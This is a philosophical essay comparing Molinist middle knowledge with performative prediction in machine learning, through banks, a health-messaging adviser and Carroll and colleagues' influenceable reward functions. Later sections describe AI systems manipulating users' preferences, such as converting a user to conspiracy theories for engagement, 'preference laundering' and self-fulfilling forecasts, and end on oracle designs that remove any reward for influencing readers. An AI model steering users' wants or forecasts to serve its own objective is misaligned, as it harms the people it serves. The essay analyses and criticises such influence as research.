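The problem is hardest to avoid when God tells people what he foresees. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus tells Peter that he will deny him three times before the cock crows. Pruss describes the circle that results if God relies on simple foreknowledge. Peter's denial explains God's belief that he will deny Jesus, the belief explains why God speaks, and hearing the prophecy affects Peter's state of mind when he makes his choice. (Like the other philosophers in this debate, Pruss treats Jesus's words as God's.)

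Flint noticed a difficulty with the idea that middle knowledge breaks the circle by letting God know, before speaking, how Peter would respond. Since God always tells the truth, Peter would deny Jesus if God told him he would, and would not deny Jesus if God told him he would not. Anyone who believes that God is always truthful can work out both statements without knowing anything about Peter. They are necessary truths, so they aren't part of middle knowledge and can't help God decide what to tell him.

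Flint's solution was to consider how Peter would act if he wrongly believed that God had made the prophecy. Peter might have misheard Jesus, for example, or hallucinated the conversation. If Peter would deny Jesus in every such case, Flint calls the counterfactuals harmonious. God can then add the case of a real prophecy, in which the denial is guaranteed, and conclude that Peter would deny Jesus however he came to hold the belief. If the counterfactuals aren't harmonious, God can choose not to make the prophecy.

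Pruss objects that this leaves out the case that matters, which is how Peter would respond to a real prophecy. Suppose Jesus wants to smile at Peter only if Peter will deny him. Knowing that Peter would deny him after imagining a smile does not establish what Peter would do after a real one. This gap is easy to notice because a real smile doesn't guarantee a denial. It is harder to notice with a real prophecy, which does guarantee one, but that guarantee comes from God's truthfulness and gives God no information about Peter.

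Pruss's repair is the general principle that people would make the same choice in two situations if the differences between them don't affect their state of mind. If Bob drinks coffee at an enemy's house, we assume he would still have drunk it if it had contained a tasteless poison. If the principle is a necessary truth, God can use how Peter would respond to an imagined prophecy to learn how he would respond to a real one. Hasker thinks the principle is probably false, because a difference in the brain could affect a decision even if the person couldn't detect it.

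Pruss thinks that a God with only simple foreknowledge could use the principle too. God would first decide that Peter will seem to hear the prophecy, leaving open whether the experience is real or a hallucination. He would then foresee the denial and make the prophecy real. Corabi and Germino reply that God can't foresee the denial before deciding what causes Peter's experience. If the cause is a real prophecy, God spoke before knowing what Peter would do, and if it is a hallucination, there was no prophecy. With middle knowledge, God can compare the possibilities before any of them happens, so a Molinist who accepts the principle avoids this problem.

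### Could God prophesy a perfect world?

If God's prophecies always come true, perhaps he could make people good by prophesying that they will be. Oppy and Saward (2014), in *Molinism and divine prophecy of free actions*, turn this thought into an argument against Molinism:

1. God can prophesy that a particular person will freely do a particular thing, as Jesus did with Peter.
2. Necessarily, if God prophesies that someone will freely do something in certain complete circumstances, that person freely does it in those circumstances. God knows this by natural knowledge.
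3. So, before creating anything, God could choose to make a world in which he prophesies a morally good choice for every person on every occasion of free choice.
4. In that world, everyone would always freely choose the good. Oppy and Saward call this a Mackie world, after the philosopher J. L. Mackie.
5. Other things being equal, a Mackie world is better than any other kind, and God could make one whichever counterfactuals of freedom were true.
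6. So if Molinism were correct, any world God made would be a Mackie world, and ours is not.

Molinists could avoid the argument by denying that God can prophesy free actions. But many Christians believe that Jesus did this when he told Peter that Peter would deny him, and they consider the denial voluntary and blameworthy.

Another reply is that prophesying everyone's choices would determine them, leaving nobody free. Oppy and Saward answer by imagining that God first creates an angel, tells it everything that will happen in the rest of creation, destroys it, and then creates the rest. They compare this with a world in which God creates the same things without the angel. If people are free in the world without the angel, they should also be free in the world with it. So God could prophesy every human choice without taking away anyone's freedom.

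A more promising reply is that God must consult his middle knowledge before he can prophesy. If Peter would not stay loyal in the courtyard, God cannot truthfully prophesy that he will. Oppy and Saward respond that the circumstances are supposed to be complete, so they include the prophecy. In circumstances that include God's prophecy of loyalty, Peter is certain to stay loyal. If God's middle knowledge includes a statement that Peter would be disloyal, it must be about circumstances without the prophecy. They accept that God must have known before creation what each free person would do, but they think that when the circumstances include a prophecy, this is natural knowledge, not middle knowledge.

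The angel story counts against this response. It supports the claim that people can be free when God has prophesied all their choices, but not the claim that God can choose what to prophesy. By the time Peter reaches the courtyard, the angel no longer exists, and Peter has never heard of it. If Peter would deny Jesus there, God could not have told the angel that Peter would stay loyal. Oppy and Saward would have to say that the message is part of the circumstances and guarantees Peter's loyalty. God could then control Peter's choice through a conversation that had no effect on him, and Molinists have good reason to reject that.

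The argument seems to go wrong in moving from the second step to the third. If a thermometer is perfectly accurate, then necessarily, whenever it reads 30 degrees, the temperature is 30 degrees. It doesn't follow that anyone can warm the room by setting the thermometer to 30. Pruss makes a related point about Peter. Necessarily, if Peter freely denied Jesus, he would freely deny someone who loved him. But God can't use this to bring about a free denial, because if he directly made Peter deny Jesus, the denial would not be free. Similarly, God could produce the words "Peter will stay loyal", but whether they were true would depend partly on Peter.

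God might still use prophecies to improve people's choices. For example, telling Peter that he would stay loyal might encourage him to do so. But God would need middle knowledge to know whether the encouragement would work. If someone would do the opposite of every encouraging prophecy they heard, God could not truthfully give them one. A world full of good prophecies may therefore not be feasible.

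A Molinist who gives this reply has to describe Peter's circumstances in a way that includes the words he hears but not that they are true. If the description included their truth, the circumstances would guarantee his choice, and the counterfactual about that choice would no longer be contingent.

### What belongs in the circumstances

God's decision to create raises the same difficulty even if he never makes a prophecy. Oppy and Saward start from Flint's view that complete circumstances include all the earlier causal activity of every agent. God is an agent and creating the world is causal activity, so Peter's circumstances include God's decision to create. But God made that decision partly because Peter would deny Jesus in the courtyard. There is no possible world in which God creates for that reason and Peter stays loyal in those circumstances. The complete circumstances therefore guarantee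 the denial, and the counterfactual is necessary instead of contingent.

A Molinist might reply that God brings about the denial only indirectly. Flint compares this indirect responsibility to that of Henry II, who asked aloud whether anyone would rid him of Thomas Becket. Four knights then killed Becket. Oppy and Saward object that the knights were independent causes of the killing, whereas nothing in creation is causally independent of God. This objection seems too quick, because Molina held that God's contribution does not determine what a free person does. But Molina's view doesn't remove the worry about God's reasons, since those already include what Peter would do.

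In *Some Puzzles About Molinist Conditionals*, Koons (2022) proves a similar result for Edward Wierenga's proposal that the circumstances include everything in the past. God has always known that Peter would deny Jesus in these circumstances, so the truth of that counterfactual is a fact about the past and therefore part of the circumstances. The counterfactual is then true in every world with exactly these circumstances, so Peter denies Jesus in every such world.

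Molinists avoid this result by leaving God's knowledge out of the circumstances, on the grounds that it doesn't cause Peter's choice. But they can't leave out details that would change his choice. Peter might deny Jesus if he were in the courtyard, but not if he were in the courtyard with a friend, so God couldn't know what Peter would do from a description that omits whether he has company.

The circumstances of a choice also have to exclude some things that happen at the moment of choice. Suppose Anna and Ben decide at the same time whether to go to a party. Anna would do whatever Ben does, and Ben would do the opposite of whatever Anna does. If each person's circumstances included the other's choice, God could know all these counterfactuals and still find no pair of choices that fits them. Koons uses a similar case to argue that Molinists need a rule excluding such circular dependence.

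Flint's rule is to include only what is causally relevant to the choice. But Koons, drawing on Zimmerman, asks why only causes should make a difference, since free choices don't follow from causal laws. Perhaps Peter would deny Jesus if a pebble had fallen on a distant hillside a thousand years earlier, and would stay loyal if it hadn't. Zimmerman calls statements like this voodoo conditionals. If many were true, God could control people by arranging trivial events that had no causal effect on them.

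One way to exclude voodoo conditionals is to count only what the person is aware of when choosing. But then, if Peter faced the same situation a thousand times, with the same thoughts and memories, he would make the same choice every time. Zimmerman thinks a really free person would not be so predictable. His objection also applies to Pruss's principle, which implies that Peter would repeat his choice whenever the occasions differed only in ways that didn't affect his state of mind.

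Adams argues that middle knowledge threatens freedom even if the circumstances don't include God's decision. According to Molinism, the order of explanation runs from the truth that Peter would deny Jesus, to God's decision to create Peter, to Peter's existence, to his choices. So this truth comes before Peter's choice, and it is inconsistent with his staying loyal in the courtyard. Adams thinks an act is free only if nothing that comes before the person's choice in that order rules out the alternative.

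Molinists reject that condition. Many hold that Peter has counterfactual power over the past, meaning that he could have stayed loyal, and if he had, God would always have known a different counterfactual. Oppy and Saward see a further problem here for Flint, who later limited complete circumstances to earlier causes that are fixed and beyond our control. If Peter had chosen differently, different worlds would have been feasible, and God might have created one with little or nothing in common with ours, so it is unclear which earlier causes, if any, are beyond Peter's control.

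Koons, who is not a Molinist, offers Molinists another way to preserve Peter's freedom. They could say that Peter was able to stay loyal even though it was true that he would deny Jesus in those circumstances. A true counterfactual would then be a reliable guide to what Peter actually does, but it would not hold in every possible world where he faces the choice. God could be certain that Peter would deny Jesus in those circumstances and plan accordingly. The drawback is that God's plan could have failed, even though he was certain that it would not.

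## How a learned model of responses differs from middle knowledge

The distribution map in machine learning has much the same form as the counterfactuals of freedom in Molinism. D(θ) gives the data that borrowers would produce in response to each model a bank could deploy, and the counterfactuals of freedom give what Peter would do in each situation he could face. Adams points out that middle knowledge extends to conditions that never come about, and D(θ) likewise extends to models that the bank never deploys.

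Both also limit what a planner can achieve. Suppose a bank is choosing between a strict model and a lenient one, and borrowers might default rarely or often under either, which makes four combinations. If borrowers would default often under the strict model and rarely under the lenient one, the bank can bring about only two of these combinations, which are its feasible worlds in the Molinist sense. A bank that tests a new model on old records is evaluating a combination it may be unable to produce, because the borrowers in those records were responding to the old model. The performatively optimal model produces the feasible combination with the lowest loss for the bank.

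The theologian Reichel (2022), in *'Worldmaking knowledge'*, compares middle knowledge with the prediction of individuals from data about other people, but does not discuss distribution maps. Comparing the map with the counterfactuals of freedom shows that a truth about people's responses can come before a planner's decision even when the planner learns it afterward.

### Prior truths and later knowledge

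In *Counterfactuals of Divine Freedom*, Cohen calls a truth prevolitional for a person if no act of that person's will even partly makes it true. The distribution map is prevolitional for the forecaster in this sense, at least in the basic framework of Perdomo and colleagues, where the map stays the same whichever model the forecaster deploys. For example, the bank's choice of model doesn't change how borrowers would respond to each possible model.

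If the bank learns how borrowers respond to a model by deploying it, its knowledge comes after its decision (postvolitional), even though the truth about their responses comes before it (prevolitional). Molinists need both the truth and God's knowledge of it to come before God's decision, and they have to defend the two claims separately. Mooney (2020), in *How God Knows Counterfactuals of Freedom*, assumes that the counterfactuals are true and tries to explain how God could know them, suggesting that God is directly acquainted with them. A bank, by contrast, has to infer from evidence what its borrowers would choose.

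This seems to put the forecaster in a very different position from the Molinist God:

1. To find the model with the lowest performative risk, a forecaster needs to know roughly how people would respond to models it hasn't tried.
2. It learns how people respond by deploying models and extrapolating from the results.
3. So what it knows about untried models depends on which models it has deployed.
4. It chose those models, so its knowledge depends on its own earlier decisions.

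Suppose two banks serve towns with identical borrowers. One bank has tried interest rates of 6% and 9%, and the other has tried 12% and 15%. Each estimates the default rate at other interest rates by drawing a straight line through the two default rates it has observed.

| Interest rate | Actual default rate | Estimate by the bank that tried 6% and 9% | Estimate by the bank that tried 12% and 15% |
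| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| 9% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 12% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 15% | 9% | 8% | 9% |

The same truths hold in both towns and the banks use the same method, but their past choices have left them with different mistakes.

Whether knowledge is postvolitional depends on which decision is meant. What a bank learned last year came after last year's decision but before this year's, so the bank can use it now. According to Cohen, Flint thinks of God as making a single decision that covers everything. On that view, a God who had to learn as a bank does would make his only decision before he had learned anything.

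### Could a theory or simulation supply the knowledge first?

Before its first deployment, a forecaster might already know something about how people will respond. It could start from a general model of human choice such as Centaur or, if it is a new bank, buy an older bank's records.

This is a good objection to the last step of the argument, because the forecaster's knowledge need not depend on its own decisions. It can come from other people's experiments or from accidents, such as a storm that closes a road and reveals which way drivers go instead. But the knowledge still depends on what actual people have done, whereas Molinists believe that God knew what people would do before there were any people. Psychologists had to run their experiments before anyone could train Centaur on the results, and Reichel notes that statistics deal only in real data, not hypothetical data.

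Relying on a theory involves this dependence too, even though somebody could think of the theory without looking at any data. A bank would have little reason to trust the theory over its rivals until some of its predictions about real people had come true. If the bank used an untested theory that turned out to be right, it would have made a lucky guess.

A detailed simulation of a particular person is probably the closest a forecaster could come to middle knowledge. Suppose scientists could scan a borrower's brain and compute how the borrower would respond to a loan that no bank has ever offered. If the state of the brain and the laws of nature together determine what the borrower would do, the simulation could work without any record of the borrower's past choices. But the borrower would have to exist first, and scientists would have to learn the relevant laws by observation. If the borrower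 has libertarian freedom, the scan would not determine the choice, and the simulation could give at most a probability.

### Could people's responses change?

The other objection is that deploying a model can change how people would respond to the next one. Borrowers who have struggled with a high interest rate may distrust the bank's later offers. How they would respond to a new model then depends partly on what the bank has already done, so the truth about their response is no longer prevolitional for the bank. Models of populations with memory allow for this dependence.

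The bank can make the truths independent of its decisions again by including its history in the circumstances. Even if borrowers' response to model B varies, it can be a fixed truth that 6% would default if the bank used model A for three years and then switched to B. Molinists do much the same when they insist on complete circumstances, which include everything that bears on the choice.

But circumstances that include the whole past never happen twice. Suppose a bank chooses between models A and B every month for ten months. There are 2,046 possible sequences of one to ten choices, and the bank will experience ten of them, each once. It can't observe how borrowers would have responded in the sixth month if it had chosen differently in the second.

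The forecaster can therefore collect repeated data only on circumstances it describes loosely, and people's responses to those may differ from one occasion to the next. If it describes the circumstances completely, the responses are fixed, but it can observe each set of circumstances at most once. The Molinist God avoids this dilemma because he doesn't learn from samples.

In practice, forecasters assume that most of the past makes no difference. If borrowers respond only to the bank's last three choices, there are just eight sequences to learn about, and a ten-month schedule such as AAABABBBAA includes them all. The bank can also test the assumption by repeating a three-month sequence later. If borrowers respond differently the second time, something else matters too, although it could be a recession rather than the bank's earlier choices. If they respond the same way, the assumption has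 passed one test, but a different history might still have changed the result.

All experimental science relies on assumptions like this, since no laboratory repeats an experiment in exactly the same circumstances. The assumptions are riskier for borrowers than for planets, because borrowers can remember what happened to them and work out what the experimenter is doing.

A bank can also learn from many borrowers at once. If it randomly offers half of them a higher rate on the same day, both groups share the same public history, so the bank doesn't need that history to recur. Comparing the groups gives the average effect of the higher rate at that time, but not the effect on any particular borrower, since each has a private history that nobody else shares.

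### Individuals and populations

Even a forecaster who knew the whole distribution map in advance would know less than the Molinist God, because the map contains less information than middle knowledge.

| | Middle knowledge | Complete knowledge of D(θ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose behavior it covers | Each possible person's | A population's |
| What it takes as the circumstances | Everything that bears on the choice | The deployed model |
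| What it gives | The choice that the person would make | How often each outcome would occur |
| What it assumes about freedom | People could choose otherwise, given all the causes | Nothing |

Suppose that 10 of every 100 borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and 15 would default at a higher one. The map contains both figures, but the bank can't use it to work out how many people would default because of the higher rate. The same ten people might default either way and five others join them, or the higher rate might frighten those ten into budgeting carefully while 15 other people default. The number who default because of the higher rate could be anywhere from 5 to 15. An experiment that measured only the two default rates could not narrow this range, however many people took part, because each borrower would get only one of the interest rates. Someone with middle knowledge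 would know which borrowers the higher rate would cause to default.

Reichel similarly contrasts God, who knows what Peter himself would do, with data analysts, who know what people similar to Peter have done and infer what he will do. Reichel's main example is a computer model that judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes". It needed 10 likes to do better than a colleague and 300 to do better than a spouse. The example doesn't support very well Reichel's claim that this kind of analysis is a technological version of middle knowledge, because a personality judgment describes what someone is already like, while a counterfactual of freedom gives what they would do in a situation they may never face. Inferring what someone would do from their personality takes evidence about how people with that personality respond when their circumstances change.

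In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a predictor that studies one person by watching them, asking questions and recording the answers. The predictor then produces a function that gives the probability of each way the person might behave in response to anything they might encounter later. This function is more like a set of counterfactuals of freedom than D(θ) is, because it describes one individual in many possible situations. But the predictor learns it from the person's past behavior, and its questions might change how the person behaves later. The function also covers only the influences on the person that the predictor can monitor.

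### Certainty and freedom

Aaronson's predictor might give probabilities because it lacks information, or because people's choices really are matters of chance. In the second case, more data would not produce certainty. Someone who knew the map exactly would still know only that 15% of borrowers would default at the higher rate.

Molinists think that, beyond the probabilities, there are truths about what each borrower would do. Adams (1977), in *Middle knowledge and the problem of evil*, denies that there are such truths. Rubio (2024), in *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument*, observes that philosophers commonly hold a similar view about a fair coin that nobody tosses, denying both that it would have landed heads and that it would have landed tails. If free choices are like this, a forecaster who knew the probabilities for every individual in every situation might know all that anyone could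 know in advance.

A forecaster doesn't need a theory of free will. A default rate that stays at 10% every year is compatible with every borrower having been able to repay, and also with earlier causes having settled each case. Molinists have to answer an objection from Climenhaga and Rubio, who argue in *Molinism* that people would not be free if God used prior truths about their choices in deciding how to create. The objection doesn't apply to a default rate, because the rate is not a truth about any one person's choice and doesn't determine which borrowers default.

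Reichel (2024), in *From Sovereignty to Omniscience*, describes digital systems that leave people's choices free but select what to show them, so that they freely choose what the system's owner wants. Reichel compares this with Molina's God, who considers all the possible situations and decides which to bring about, and doubts that the mere ability to choose otherwise is worth much if someone else arranges the options. The comparison describes the owners' aims better than their demonstrated abilities. Even in the two-square experiment, people chose the adversary's target only 70% of the time. In an earlier paper, Reichel suggests that targeted advertising might increase "conversion rates" by 1,400%, but reports in a footnote being unable to trace the evidence for the underlying claim.

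### Predicting one's own decisions

People's responses also depend on what they expect the planner to do next. A borrower might accept a high interest rate if she expects the bank to lower it after a year of regular payments. To predict whether she will accept and then repay, the bank needs to know something about its own future decisions. Zezulka and Genin point out in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that what counts as accurate becomes ambiguous when predictions guide the allocation of social goods. For example, a student might have a 60% chance of graduating without a tutor and an 80% chance with one. The school can't choose a single forecast without knowing whether it will provide the tutor.

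Could a planner predict itself the way it predicts everyone else? Molinists face this question about counterfactuals of divine freedom, such as "if these were the true counterfactuals about creatures, God would freely create world W". God knows which counterfactuals about creatures are true. If he also knew this one before deciding, he could infer that he was going to create W. Molina thought that this would leave God unable to choose anything else. He therefore held that counterfactuals about God's choices, unlike those about creatures, depend on God's decision.

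Cohen argues that Molinists are not entitled to make this exception. Suppose that Roy would freely order pizza if he went to a certain restaurant. Molinists think this is true even if Roy never goes, so his ordering pizza can't be what makes it true. The truth is therefore prevolitional for Roy as well as for God. As with Peter, Molinists also think that Roy could have chosen differently, and that a different counterfactual would then have been true. If a prior truth about Roy's order leaves him free, a prior truth about God's creation should leave God free. Unless the two cases differ in some relevant way, Molinists have to accept that God knew what he would create before he decided to create it.

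Molina treated God's own choices differently from ours because he thought that knowing what a person would do requires a mind that infinitely surpasses that person's, and God's mind surpasses ours but not his own. Cohen finds this obscure, and adds that it would limit only what God knows before deciding, not what is true before he decides. But a limit on God's knowledge would still stop him from predicting his own decision, so Cohen's argument depends on rejecting Molina's doctrine altogether. Cohen also considers whether foreknowledge of one's own actions might be a special threat to freedom, but finds it hard to see how learning what one will do could take away the ability to do something else.

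If Cohen is right, Molinism implies that God can't deliberate about what to create. Cohen holds that nobody can rationally deliberate between options while being certain which one they will take. The philosopher Dana Nelkin offers a counterexample. Someone having dinner at a favorite restaurant gets a call from a friend in need, and might be certain of going to help without having decided to yet. Cohen replies that the diner may still be deliberating about how to help, or whether to have dessert first. If the only way to save the friend were to press a button at an exact moment, and the diner was certain of pressing it, there would be nothing left to deliberate about.

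Cohen thinks that God might need to weigh his reasons even if he is aware of all of them at once. God may not be able to avoid deliberating by seeing which world is best, Cohen argues, because there may be no best feasible world. Several could be equally good, or for each there could be a better one.

Rubio sides with Molina, writing that no set of conditionals could determine what God would do without God's agreement. Oppy and Saward describe how God might agree. On their account of Molinism, God decides which world to create and also which world he would have created if the counterfactuals about creatures had been different. This complete policy would let him know what he would do in each case. Cohen could still ask why Roy can't make counterfactuals about himself true by adopting a policy of ordering pizza. Molinists can't allow that, because God has to know before Roy exists what Roy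 would order. This explains why they need to treat God and Roy differently, but not what makes the two cases different.

A bank could predict its next decision by training a model on its past ones. But if it were certain the prediction was right, by Cohen's standard it would have nothing left to decide. The bank would usually do better to adopt a policy, such as lowering the interest rate after twelve punctual payments, and tell borrowers about it. It would then know what it will do because it has already decided.

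However, a bank that is still learning can't know all its future choices this way. To know now which interest rate next year's data will favor, it would already need some of the information it is waiting for. It can plan responses to possible results, as God does in Oppy and Saward's account, but only to those it has thought of.

### Too many truths or too few

Knowing how people would respond is useful only if the planner still has something to choose. Rubio argues that middle knowledge could leave God with almost nothing. Suppose that these three counterfactuals are true:

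- If it rained, Ruth would stay at home.
- If it didn't rain, Tom would visit Ruth.
- If Tom visited Ruth, she would stay at home.

God can choose the weather, but Ruth stays at home either way. The three counterfactuals together determine what she does before God has decided anything. Enough truths like this could determine what everyone does. Rubio calls this loss of God's options a "providential collapse".

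The simplest version of the argument uses circumstances that always hold, such as two plus two being four. It assumes that, in any given circumstances, a person either would or would not take a given action. So it is either true or false that Ruth would go to university if two plus two were four. Since two plus two is four, this settles whether she goes, if she exists. The same reasoning applies to everything else she might do, so God's only choice would be whether to create her. Even that choice would not be entirely free, because if Ruth's life includes a conversation with Tom, God has to create both of them or neither.

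Molinists can avoid this version by insisting on complete circumstances, which they have other reasons to want. Rubio thinks a collapse would still be possible, because the only feasible worlds might be ones in which people do almost exactly what they actually do, but he acknowledges that he can't construct a full example to prove it. Molinists could also adopt a weaker logic, which would let fewer facts follow from the counterfactuals. But then there might be too few true counterfactuals for God to know what anyone would do, which would leave him unable to plan.

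God therefore needs a set of counterfactuals that is neither too rich nor too thin, and he has no control over which set he gets. Rubio argues that this conflicts with the traditional belief that God's important attributes, including his power to govern the world, don't depend on anything outside himself. This worry about luck is more serious than the argument from arithmetic, which is easy to avoid. Molinists already accept that God might be unable to create some of the best worlds, and it is hard to see why the limits couldn't be much tighter.

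A forecaster's ability to plan also depends on truths it doesn't control. It can plan only if people's responses vary with the model it deploys, and vary regularly enough to learn. If people behave the same way whichever model it deploys, it can't steer them, however well it knows them. If their behavior changes erratically from one model to the next, past deployments are no guide to new ones. In the erratic case, the truths about people's responses may all exist but the forecaster can't learn them, whereas in Rubio's thin case there are no such truths for God to know. God would also know which situation he was in before creating anything, while a bank may have to deploy several models on its borrowers to find out.

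## What follows for a system that steers people by predicting them

Suppose a public health service wants a million people to exercise more. It runs a program, the adviser, that predicts how each person would respond to each possible message and sends each person one message a week. The service means well, and exercise would benefit nearly all of these people. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume everyone starts with the same chance of responding to each message.

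| Message | Share who exercise that week | Expected squared error of a correct forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 0.210 |
| Gloomy: people like you rarely keep this up | 10% | 0.090 |
| Encouraging: a pleasant walk nearby and a time to start | 45% | 0.248 |
| Frightening: a description of a heart attack | 50% | 0.250 |

If the service rewarded the adviser only for accuracy, the gloomy message would score best because it would help make itself true, just as a newspaper could improve its score by announcing that a bank run was certain. The service would soon notice that hardly anyone was exercising. An adviser whose forecasts were accurate while exercise increased would be harder to judge.

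### What an accurate record leaves open

The adviser sends everyone the encouraging message and forecasts that 45% of people will exercise, and 45% do. The service can't tell from this record alone whether the message raised the share from 30%, lowered it from 60% or made no difference. The forecast is equally accurate in all three cases, so its accuracy is no evidence that the adviser doesn't change people's behavior.

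Accurate forecasts are also weak evidence that the adviser understands the people it advises. One adviser might have learned that people exercise more when they have a definite plan, and another only that 45% of people exercise in weeks when this message goes out. Their forecasts would be identical until the service changed something, such as suggesting a swim instead of a walk. Only the first adviser would then have a reason to expect a similar result.

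Perhaps a health service doesn't need that kind of understanding. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, describe a model as the best available compression of the usable patterns in its data. They would judge it by comparing the results when an organization acts on it with the results of what the organization did before. One of their examples is a system that scores police officers for their risk of serious incidents so that supervisors can step in early and change the officers' behavior. By the same standard, the health adviser is good if it gets more people to exercise than the service's old leaflets did, even if nobody can explain why.

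This is a sensible way to judge an adviser in use, but it replaces accuracy with a comparison, so it supports the point about accurate records. Understanding also becomes useful again when the service wants to try something new or work in another country. De Unánue and Sobrino themselves say that a model depends on its organization and its time and does not transfer.

A better objection is that some accurate forecasts do show understanding. If the service assigned messages at random and the adviser correctly predicted the response to each one, including messages it had never sent before, it would be hard to deny that the adviser had learned something about how people respond. The objection holds for forecasts that have passed such a test, but not for an adviser that has only predicted responses to the messages it prefers to send. An adviser that passed could still steer people, and what it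 had learned would make it better at doing so.

### Arranging circumstances and forming people

In Luke's Gospel, Jesus sends his disciples to fetch a donkey and tells them to say to its owner, "The Lord has need of it." The owner lets them take it. In *Modest Molinism*, Bergmann (2024) discusses this as a possible case of God controlling a free action. A Molinist can say that God knew which words the owner would freely respond to. The health adviser also chooses words by predicting the response to them.

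Critics such as William Hasker and Nick Trakakis object that such control is manipulation and would leave people unfree. Molinists can answer that God arranges the circumstances but doesn't make the counterfactuals of freedom true. Bergmann compares these truths to a hand of cards that nobody in particular dealt to God. The owner could also have refused, and if he had, the counterfactual about him would have been false.

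In the adviser's first week, its makers could offer a similar defense, because the adviser had not shaped how people reacted to its messages. A year later, the defense is weaker. Maria, for example, used to be relaxed about her health. She responded slightly better to frightening messages than to encouraging ones, so the adviser sent her fifty frightening ones. She now worries every day, and a frightening message gets her out of the house almost every time. It is true that Maria would exercise if she received one, but largely because the adviser's earlier messages made her anxious.

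The adviser's makers are responsible for Maria's anxiety, even if it was true from the start that fifty frightening messages would make her anxious. They might reply that the adviser didn't make that true, counting its whole history as part of the circumstances, as a bank could. But the same defense would wrongly excuse someone who got Maria addicted to a drug, since he could say she was already the kind of person who would become addicted if he gave it to her.

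The Molinist God doesn't entirely escape this problem, because if he arranged Maria's childhood, he arranged much of what formed her character. The Molinist defense can show at most that her choices are her own, not that the arrangement was good. To defend the arrangement, Bergmann appeals to God's character and his special relationship with the people he creates. "Manipulation" suggests bad motives and a lack of respect, and a perfectly good creator would have neither. A health service can have good motives, but it can't guarantee that it will never make mistakes.

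The adviser has more in common with the God of open theism, who does not know in advance everything that people will freely do. Bergmann points out that this God could still influence people greatly by knowing their motives, weaknesses and histories. He compares this to the control parents have over their children, or con artists over their victims. Both parents and con artists use this kind of knowledge, so having it doesn't settle which of them the adviser resembles.

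#### The comparison with parents and teachers

Parents and teachers form people's dispositions all the time, and we usually approve. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desires through habit, and note that public health officials treat the desire to smoke as something they may legitimately try to change. If a teacher may spend a year getting a child to like reading, it is hard to see why an adviser may not do the same to get Maria to like walking.

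This defeats any general objection to forming dispositions, but it doesn't restore the Molinist defense. If a teacher made a child terrified of mistakes, nobody would excuse her on the grounds that she had only arranged the child's circumstances. We would ask what she was trying to teach, how she went about it, and whether the child could now manage without her. Bergmann likewise accepts that well-meaning parents can control their children too much.

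Two differences make the adviser harder to defend than a teacher. A child will pick up habits from somebody, so parents can't avoid the responsibility, whereas Maria was an adult with settled attitudes when the messages began. The adviser could also make a million people anxious in the same year, while a bad teacher affects a few classes, and people can see what went wrong by comparing them with other teachers' classes. These are reasons for caution rather than a ban. An adviser would be quite like a good teacher if it taught Maria to plan her own week and then sent fewer messages, but not if it kept her frightened, even if she exercised just as much.

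### Wants that the system can change

The service might try to settle the matter by giving Maria whatever she wants, but the adviser may have changed what she wants too. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem by letting an AI system's actions change the person's reward function, which is the rule the person uses to score what the system does.

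In the main example, the system can either show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. Bob would initially score the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing counts as zero, the best action depends on which of Bob's scores the system adds up.

| Whose judgment counts | What the system does |
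| --- | --- |
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it takes only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| That of every Bob he could become, each of whom can veto anything worse than inaction | Nothing |

In the first row, the system loses 100 points on the first exposure, recovers them on the second, and comes out ahead on the third. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time have roughly this objective. They compare the second row to training chatbots on ratings people give after reading the responses. They examined eight objectives in all and found that each either permits influence people might object to or is too cautious to be practical.

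Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Under the first objective, a system that plans only one step ahead has no time to gain from converting Bob. But it may choose clickbait, which raises engagement now and reduces trust later. A system that planned further ahead would avoid it.

We can't tell from the scores which changes are good. Maria might score a morning run at −100 today and at +100 once running has become a habit. The arithmetic is the same as in Bob's case, but many people would welcome the change in Maria. What she would want depends on whether she is asked before or after the change, and the service has to choose between the two answers on some basis other than her scores.

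One natural proposal is for the system to follow the wants a person would have after careful thought. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. On this view, answers people give after considering all the relevant information deserve more weight. Good friends seem to reason similarly. Carroll and colleagues point out that people often help one another acceptably without any theory of how to treat changing preferences, and they hope AI assistants can do the same.

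The proposal works best if Maria gets her information from many places. If most of it comes from the adviser, the adviser also affects what she thinks carefully about. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually builds its own objectives into its users' wishes while appearing to serve them. This could happen unintentionally. Carroll and colleagues describe a health assistant trained to maximize a user's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up content with a bad diet.

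Kanwal and Tran propose several limits that would apply together. One requires that people mostly endorse what happened when they look back on it. This limit alone would permit Bob's conversion. Another limits how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences compared with a baseline. They suggest the baseline for a tutoring program might be a human tutor instead of no tutor. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's present preferences come from addiction. An adviser that left a smoker's desires untouched would leave the tobacco company's influence in place. The service therefore has to choose a baseline and should be ready to defend it to the people it advises.

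### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Some researchers hope to make powerful AI systems safer by using them only as oracles, which answer questions and do nothing else. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that performativity is a problem for oracles too. To avoid this problem, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed an oracle that gains nothing from influencing its readers. In occasional, randomly chosen cases called erasures, a mechanism hides the oracle's forecast from everyone, waits for the outcome, and scores the forecast automatically. The rest of the time, people read the forecast and the oracle receives no reward.

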